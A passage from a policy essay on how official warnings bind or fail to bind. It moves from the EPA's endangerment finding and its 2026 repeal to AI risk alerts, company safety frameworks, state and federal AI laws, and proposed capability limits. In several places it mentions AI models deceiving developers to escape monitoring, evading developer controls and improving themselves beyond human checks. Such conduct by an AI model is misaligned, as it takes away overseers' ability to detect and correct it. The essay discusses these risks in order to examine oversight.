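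The next administration found in December 2009 that six greenhouse gases in the atmosphere endanger public health and welfare, and that emissions from new vehicles contribute to them. The EPA put the vehicles' share at 4.3 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. It answered the objection that this was too small to matter by saying that "contributors must do their part", since otherwise every country and industry could excuse itself on the same grounds.

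The first standards followed in 2010. Industry groups and several states challenged the finding, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld it in 2012. According to Legal Planet's *Dissecting the Attacks on the Endangerment Finding* (2025), the Supreme Court reversed another part of that court's decision but refused to review the part upholding the finding.

The best evidence that the duty worked is that President Trump's first administration still issued standards for cars, although it wanted weaker rules. The standards it issued in April 2020 required improvements of about 1.5 per cent a year, down from about 5 under the previous rules. While the finding stood, even an unwilling EPA had to regulate, though it could argue over how strict to be. Parliaments' declarations of a climate emergency are official but symbolic, and none has obliged a ministry to act in this way.

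### The repeal of 2026

The finding compelled regulation, so an administration that wanted none had to remove it. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump ordered a review of whether the finding was lawful and still applicable. The EPA proposed a repeal in August and received about 572,000 comments. On 12 February 2026 it rescinded the finding, together with every federal greenhouse gas standard for vehicles, and the repeal took effect on 20 April. In a fact sheet, the EPA called this the largest deregulatory action in American history and said it would save more than $1.3 trillion in vehicle costs.

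In EPA's final rule, *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), the agency repealed its finding of danger by arguing that it had never had the power to act. It said that it still had concerns about the science but was not basing the repeal on any new finding about it. The agency had earlier proposed, as an alternative, to find that there was no danger, drawing on a report by five scientists whom the Department of Energy had picked to criticise mainstream climate science. But in January 2026 a federal court declared that the department had broken the law on advisory committees by letting the group work without open meetings or fair balance. The National Academies of Sciences had meanwhile submitted a report defending the science.

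Several of its arguments matter for anyone designing a binding alarm.

The Court's 2007 ruling concerned the words "air pollutant", and the EPA now relied on the words "air pollution". It read them to mean pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, as smog does. Under that reading, a gas can be a pollutant under the Act even if its effect on the global climate is not pollution under section 202. The agency also argued that a question this large is for Congress to settle unless Congress has clearly said otherwise, a doctrine the Supreme Court used in 2022 to limit the EPA's rules for power plants. This is a serious legal argument before the present Court, but the agency's reading of "air pollution" implies that a law could cover carbon dioxide as a pollutant while ignoring the main reason to control it.

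The agency also objected to how the 2009 finding was made. The Administrator had judged the danger in a separate document and worked out the standards later. Under the new reading, the EPA may not "issue standalone findings that trigger a duty to regulate" without drawing up the standards at the same time. Making officials consider the cost of a duty before they create it has some merit. But the rule would also prevent anyone at the EPA from officially stating that a pollutant is dangerous until the agency was ready to say what regulating it would cost, and officials would see that cost while they were still deciding whether the danger was real.

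The EPA's remaining argument was that regulation would be futile. It estimated that removing all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would make the world 0.013°C cooler by 2050 than otherwise, and 0.037°C cooler by 2100. It called this effect trivial compared with the 0.14°C variation in measured global temperature over the past decade. The comparison is poor because year-to-year variation does not cancel a lasting change in the average. The argument also has a deeper flaw, which the EPA had anticipated in its 2009 finding. If the world's emissions were divided into 25 equal shares of 4 per cent, regulating any one share would look about as futile as regulating American vehicles, even though the shares together account for all emissions.

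The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Trump EPA's Endangerment Finding Repeal* contends that such arguments still depend on disputing climate science, and that calling them legal lets the agency avoid proving them. The organisation is suing over the repeal, so it is not neutral. It has a point about futility, because the claim that an effect is too small to matter is a claim about the climate. It is less persuasive about the meaning of "air pollution", which a court could decide either way without consulting the science.

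The choice of legal argument also affects how long the repeal could last. If it rested on a new scientific finding, a later administration could counter with another. But the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program points out that if the courts agree that the EPA has no authority, future administrations could not regulate greenhouse gases under the Act unless Congress changed it. The programme adds that industry might regret such a victory, because without federal regulation in the way, companies could face nuisance suits over their emissions and states might write their own rules.

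Seventeen health and environmental organisations sued on the day the EPA published the repeal, and 18 young people filed their own challenge that day. In March, 24 states and about a dozen cities and counties joined the challenge, while 25 other states asked to defend the repeal. The challengers face a difficult case because the agency designed its main grounds to stand independently, so that losing on one would leave the others in place.

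The case has moved slowly. Some challengers asked the court to wait while the EPA reconsidered, because the agency had run its temperature modelling after public comment had closed. The young people asked the court to suspend the repeal in the meantime, which the carmakers' trade association opposed. On 5 October 2026 the appeals court in Washington refused both requests, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA* (2026), and gave the parties 30 days to propose a format for their written arguments. It had not yet ruled on whether the repeal was lawful. Unless a court rules otherwise, carmakers have no federal greenhouse gas standards to meet.

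### Who resists a warning, and why?

The endangerment finding suggests that legal effect makes a warning harder to ignore, but also gives everyone who would bear the cost of acting on it a reason to delay, dispute or overturn it. Suppose that new rules would cost an industry $10 billion. If a symbolic warning raises the chance of those rules by two percentage points, stopping it is worth up to $200 million to the industry. If a binding finding raises the chance by 80 points, stopping it is worth up to $8 billion, or 40 times as much, even if both describe the same danger in the same words.

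Opponents of the EPA's endangerment finding spent ten years keeping the agency from making it, litigated against it once it existed and repealed it when they had the chance. That history fits the idea that declarations meet resistance because they trigger obligations, but governments have also resisted famine classifications, which bind nobody. Israel demanded that one be retracted in 2025. Sudan's government suspended its participation in the IPC in December 2024, just before a report that famine was spreading there. In South Sudan in 2020, analysts could not agree on how many people were in Phase 5 in six counties, and the IPC (2020) had to send the question for outside review. The government then declined to endorse the conclusion that famine was likely in part of one county.

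These governments had reasons to fear the classification apart from any duty attached to it. A finding of man-made famine can embarrass a government in front of its allies and serve as evidence in court. The International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for Netanyahu's arrest in November 2024, partly over the alleged use of starvation as a method of war. Similarly, WHO's officials feared in 2014 that an Ebola declaration would lead to travel bans, which the law did not require and WHO advised against.

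So the trade-off is real, but people resist any burden they expect a warning to bring, whether or not the law imposes it. A legal duty makes that burden more certain and establishes in advance who will bear it. It also gives opponents something definite to attack, such as a rule that a court can strike down or an agency can withdraw.

Some parties with money at stake may want the alarm to be raised. In June 2009 WHO raised its swine flu alert to the highest phase, pandemic, which activated contracts requiring some European governments to buy vaccine. The flu turned out milder than many had feared, and governments were left with surplus doses. Members of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accused WHO of having exaggerated under the influence of drug companies. A later review found no evidence of that. But when a declaration triggers spending, people will suspect its makers of acting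 too quickly as readily as too slowly, and WHO had made the suspicion worse by keeping its committee members' names secret until afterwards.

People who issue warnings also feel pressure, even when nobody threatens them. A Director-General who knows that a declaration may wreck a poor country's economy will want to be surer of the facts than an epidemiologist writing an article, and that takes time. The Bulletin's board has no such reason to wait, because moving the clock's hand does not ground flights. It also needs no government's consent or data, and it can criticise three nuclear powers in one statement. Drafters of AI rules have to choose between these two kinds of warning when they decide what, if anything, a warning should trigger.

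Resistance also has a benefit, because it makes the body that issued a declaration justify it. Because the 2009 finding had consequences, the EPA had to publish its evidence and answer its critics, which it did in eleven volumes, and then defend the finding in court, where it survived. When Israel challenged the Gaza classification, the IPC had to explain in public how its analysts had measured children's arms. The Clock's board can speak bluntly because its declarations trigger no obligations, but for the same reason it doesn't have to show how it reached them, and nobody has been able to put it through comparable scrutiny.

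| | Famine classification | International health emergency | US endangerment finding | Doomsday Clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | IPC analysts, with a review by outside experts | WHO's Director-General, after expert advice | The head of the EPA | The Science and Security Board |
| Test | Numerical thresholds for food, child malnutrition and deaths | An extraordinary event that threatens other states and may need a joint response | Pollution that may reasonably be expected to endanger health or welfare | None published |
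| What must follow | Nothing | WHO must work to improve access to medicines; states keep the duties they already had | The EPA had to set vehicle emission standards | Nothing |
| What may follow | More aid, diplomatic pressure, use as evidence in court | Non-binding recommendations; travel bans, often against advice | The EPA could choose how strict to be | Whatever the public and governments decide |
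| How it ends | New data fall below the thresholds | The Director-General ends it | Repeal by the EPA, a court ruling or a new law | It never does; the board can only move the hand |
| What has gone wrong | Late by design; governments dispute it or withhold data | Late for Ebola and COVID-19; many states were slow to prepare | Ten years of delay, then repeal in 2026 | Little evidence that governments act on it |

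## Which AI warnings oblige anyone to act?

No official can declare a global AI emergency the way one official can declare an international health emergency. Business schools, campaigners, companies, state governments and a European panel of scientists each have their own way of warning about AI, but as of December 2026 only a few of those warnings have any legal effect.

### A second clock and a public statement

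IMD, a business school in Lausanne, has run an AI Safety Clock since September 2024. IMD took the idea from the Bulletin, but midnight on its clock stands for a single danger, "uncontrolled artificial general intelligence". IMD's *AI Safety Clock* defines this as AI systems that operate without human oversight and could cause significant harm. That is close to the loss of control that the Bulletin left out of its 2026 statement.

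Electronics Media's *AI Safety Clock shows current level of risk to humanity* gives the clock's first setting as 29 minutes to midnight. In September 2025, IMD moved the hand four minutes, its largest step, to 20 minutes to midnight (IMD, 2025). IMD moved it to 18 minutes in March 2026 (IMD, 2026), and it was still there that September.

IMD's setters follow new rules on AI, how well AI reasons, how far it can work without people, and how far it can act on the physical world. These criteria don't explain why the clock moved four minutes in one half-year and only two in the next. IMD and the Bulletin also don't use a common scale, so taking both clocks literally would mean that uncontrolled AI is nearly thirteen times as far off as catastrophe in general. IMD moved its clock's hand 11 minutes in 18 months, and at that pace the hand would reach midnight around August 2028.

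On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published a statement warning about Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, including one from Steven Pinker, who had dismissed the Doomsday Clock as a stunt.

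The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. That range makes the list impressive but harder to interpret, since a person can think Anthropic is hypocritical without thinking AI is very dangerous. The statement changed nobody's legal duties, but investors had a reason to read it because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it came out.

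### Europe's panel of scientists

The European Union's AI Act gives expert warnings a formal place in law. It sets special rules for general-purpose models (those that can do many kinds of task) that carry "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations (single calculations, such as additions). Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about twelve days to reach that total.

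A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition or learning that it will. It can argue that its model does not deserve the label. If the label stands, Article 55 requires the developer to:

- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents without undue delay;
- protect the model against theft and intrusion.

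The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. The duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them followed a year later.

The number of operations used to train a model triggers these obligations, whether or not any scientist raises an alarm. That number is easy to check, but it measures the computing that went into a model, not what the model can do. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability sixfold every year. If a model took 10²⁶ operations to train, one with the same abilities would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later and 2.8 × 10²⁴ a year after that, well below the threshold.

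Under Article 90 of the EU AI Act, a scientific panel may send a "qualified alert" about a model that the Act's compute threshold misses. The alert goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, the panel must have reason to suspect either that a model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that it meets the conditions of Article 51. "Reason to suspect" is a low bar, which suits a danger that experts still dispute.

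A qualified alert needs a simple majority of the panel's members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The text on ai-act-law.eu requires the alert to give reasons, describe the facts and name a contact at the company. After informing the board that represents the member states, the Commission "may exercise" its powers to assess the matter, which include demanding documents and evaluating the model. If it finds a serious and substantiated concern, it can require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also classify a model below the computing threshold as posing systemic risk, in which case the duties of Article 55 apply.

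But "may" means the Commission can also do nothing. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163*, from the Act's preamble, is more encouraging because it describes alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". A preamble helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty of its own. The Commission could use most of these powers without an alert. The panel adds a reasoned, written warning that officials would find awkward to have ignored if things later went wrong.

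The Commission appointed the panel's members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, and the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* gives their number as 60. An alert therefore needs 31 votes if all the seats are filled. No alert appears to have become public, but Article 90 does not require anyone to publish one, so this is only weak evidence that the panel has never sent one.

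### Promises a company can change

The most detailed thresholds for dangerous AI are in documents that developers wrote for themselves. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a policy under which it would pause training if its safety measures fell behind what its models could do. In February 2026 it withdrew the commitment to pause even if other developers did not, arguing that the world may be less safe if one careful developer stops while less careful ones continue.

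That argument has the same structure as the example of two governments that would each slow down only if the other did. It may well be correct, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it also had competitors, and it made the promise anyway. Outsiders who had relied on the promise had no right to hold the company to it.

Anthropic delayed a model nine months after dropping the commitment. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that chief executive Dario Amodei put off the first stage of training the company's next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. So a company may pause without having promised to, and presumably it may also promise to pause and then not do so.

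OpenAI's case is harder to interpret. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework set two levels for dangerous abilities, High and Critical. A model would reach the Critical level for cyber attacks if, for instance, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Models at the High level needed safeguards before release. Models at the Critical level also needed them during development, and OpenAI was to halt further development until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level.

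OpenAI has since rated two models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, as Critical for cyber attacks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, supported the rating in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). Both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, although the institute had switched off their safeguards and nobody was defending the network.

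GPT-6.2 Astra is nevertheless on sale to the public. OpenAI may have concluded that its safeguards met the Critical standard, or it may have revised the standard. It could do either, because it writes and interprets the policy and can amend it. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) relays the company's statement that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. That doesn't establish whether the Critical rating caused the pause.

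The White House has tried to make such promises collective. In September 2026 six developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a four-point plan for independent audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, treats it as a decision to stay with self-regulation. The plan had no dates at first. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the ones the companies have now accepted:

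| By | Each company will |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

Anyone will be able to check in January whether the auditors have contracts, which is an improvement over a promise without dates. But the commitments are voluntary, and the companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

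### Reports to the states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some company promises enforceable. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and a company that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million. A company can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so a withdrawal like Anthropic's remains lawful.

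Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Such incidents include injuries that result from losing control of a model. They also include cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring and this makes a catastrophe materially more likely, unless the deception occurs in a test designed to provoke it. A catastrophe means a single event that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

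New York's RAISE Act gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

These are duties to report to the state. Neither law obliges an official who receives a report to act on it, and the Office of Emergency Services cannot order a company to switch a model off.

Both state laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of the most capable models in the world may therefore fall outside the state laws, which were written for such models, but still be covered by the European one.

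For part of 2026, it seemed that Congress might override state AI laws. In June, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI proposed that Congress copy California's and New York's rules and an Illinois bill into federal law, then bar states from adding their own. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that a draft federal bill from the same month might displace three state laws on frontier developers.

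### Three bills and a leaked draft

Federal law is now less likely to override state AI laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three main federal proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, and note that none would override stronger state laws. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

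| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards, which apply before internal use as well as release |

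The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the only one of these proposals with a Republican backer. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, require developers to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues note that CAISI could use this power to effectively ban fully automated AI research.

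Most of the AI safety bill's measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it on January 1, 2027, they would begin in July 2028. By then, AI could complete tasks 32 times as long if progress continued at the rate METR measured. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes these as powers to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

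Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* sensibly objects that a law can authorise a shutdown in one sentence and still leave officials unsure what evidence would justify it, or whether anyone has tested the procedure. A vague trigger lets officials respond to a danger nobody foresaw, but it also gives companies plenty to argue about in court, as the fight over the endangerment finding illustrates.

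Anthropic has circulated a draft bill with much narrower conditions for government action, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a risk.

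Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the bill would make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. He has a point about the word "imminent". A model that makes the next one more dangerous may not pose an imminent risk itself, and by the time the next one does, its developer has already built it.

Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, plans a bill that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and would add criminal penalties, according to Stan (2026) in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. No federal law currently requires developers to evaluate a model's risks before they release it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, which was written in support of a separate bill.

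### A limit that labs could set together

Developers have also begun to discuss limits they might share. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI wants the first check to test how well people can monitor a model, but has not set the exact threshold.

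The proposed yardstick is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. For each word in a test passage, one looks up the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. If those probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that gives two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Researchers often report the logarithm of this number, called the loss. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit would be a minimum that developers agree not to go below until their safeguards are ready.

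Perplexity is attractive for this purpose because it is a single number and every developer already tracks something like it. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in reply and offered to work on shared measures. But he thinks perplexity would be a poor limit by itself, because it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

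Developers normally measure perplexity after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for solving problems, writing code and behaving well. A developer that had promised not to go below a perplexity of 4 could stop the first stage at 4.1 and use all its remaining computing power for reinforcement learning. This would keep the promise, but the finished model might be far better at hacking or AI research than one that had gone below 4.

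OpenAI's answer is to use perplexity alongside other tests, which would help if those tests covered the finished model. But developers would have to agree on those tests too. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the whole proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This seems too harsh, because a limit that holds until a developer meets a condition is still a limit. The criticism is fair for the present version, though, which has no number and no one to enforce it.

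### One warning, every channel

Suppose that in December 2026 an outside evaluator reads an AI company's records and concludes that AI has roughly tripled the speed of the company's research. The company's scientists read the same records and think the speed has risen by about 40 per cent. The model doing the work is not on sale. It has not hurt or deceived anyone, and it has not escaped.

Such a gain matters because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement. If each successor speeds up work on the next, people may have less and less time to find out whether any of them is misaligned.

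The two sides could accept the same figure for how much AI speeds up coding and still reasonably disagree this much about whether something alarming has happened. Suppose AI has made coding ten times faster and changed nothing else. If coding used to take 75 per cent of a research project's time, the project now takes 25 + 7.5 = 32.5 per cent as long, which is about a threefold gain. If coding took only 30 per cent, the project still takes 73 per cent as long, because researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments or deciding what to try.

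Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates, using ratings from the company's own models, that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest thing to an outside check. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the details could speed up other developers, a reasonable concern that is also convenient for the company.

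The table follows the imagined warning through each channel. The last two rows describe rules that do not yet exist.

| Channel | Who could declare it | On what test | How soon | Who must act | Who could overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Bulletin's or IMD's clock | Its setters | Their judgement | Any day, though the Bulletin keeps to January | Nobody | Nobody outside |
| EU qualified alert | A majority of the scientific panel | Reason to suspect a concrete risk in the EU | After a vote; Article 90 sets no deadline for a response | Nobody; the Commission may investigate | The Commission, by doing nothing |
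| A company's own threshold | The company | Its own definition | When it chooses | The company, while its policy stands | Its leaders |
| White House plan | An auditor | None agreed | After the companies hire auditors | Nobody | The company |
| California's SB 53 | The company | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The company must report | Courts, in a dispute over penalties |
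| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The company | A safety incident | 72 hours | The company must report | Courts, in a dispute over penalties |
| SAFE AI Act, if passed | CAISI or the Commerce Secretary | Standards still to come; serious and immediate danger for emergency orders | Emergency orders almost at once, the rest after 18 months | The developer | Courts or Congress |
| Shared capability limits, if agreed | Each developer | Perplexity and other tests | When a model reaches the limit | That developer | The same developer |

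The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market, and the model in the example is one of these. The European panel otherwise looks like the best place to take this warning, because its members need only suspect a risk and the Act's preamble lists models "training other models" among the dangers. The Commission could look at the earlier models that the company sells in Europe, but those are not the ones causing concern. The panel could ask the Commission to demand the redacted records, but the Commission may refuse.

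OpenAI has a threshold for almost exactly this case. The April 2025 version of its framework set the Critical level for self-improvement at a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Even the evaluator's threefold figure would fall short of that, and the threshold applies only at OpenAI. Anthropic's 14-day wait has the advantage that it would apply whoever was right about the speed-up, but two weeks may not be long enough to settle the disagreement.

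In California the company would have no incident to report. The faster research might appear in its next summary of the risks from internal use if the company considered it a catastrophic risk, but here it does not. SB 53 also protects employees who report a serious danger to the authorities, so a worried researcher could send the evaluator's figures to the attorney general. The attorney general could sue if the company had broken the law, but tripling the speed of research is lawful.

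Among the federal proposals, the MONITOR Act centres on approval before release, but this model may do all its work before anyone applies to release it. Anthropic's draft has no provision triggered by faster research, though Amodei was arguing for one a few weeks after the draft leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists a speed limit to prevent full self-improvement among his principles for legislation. The SAFE AI Act would cover the case best, since CAISI could limit the rate of progress before anyone had proved an immediate danger. Khanna's ban might cover it too, depending on how much human involvement a company could cite.

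Until a bill like that passes, the evaluator can publish its conclusion immediately, and newspapers will probably report it, but the company can reply that its own scientists disagree. No official in Washington, Sacramento or Brussels then has to ask for the redacted pages, and the research can continue regardless of who is right about its speed.
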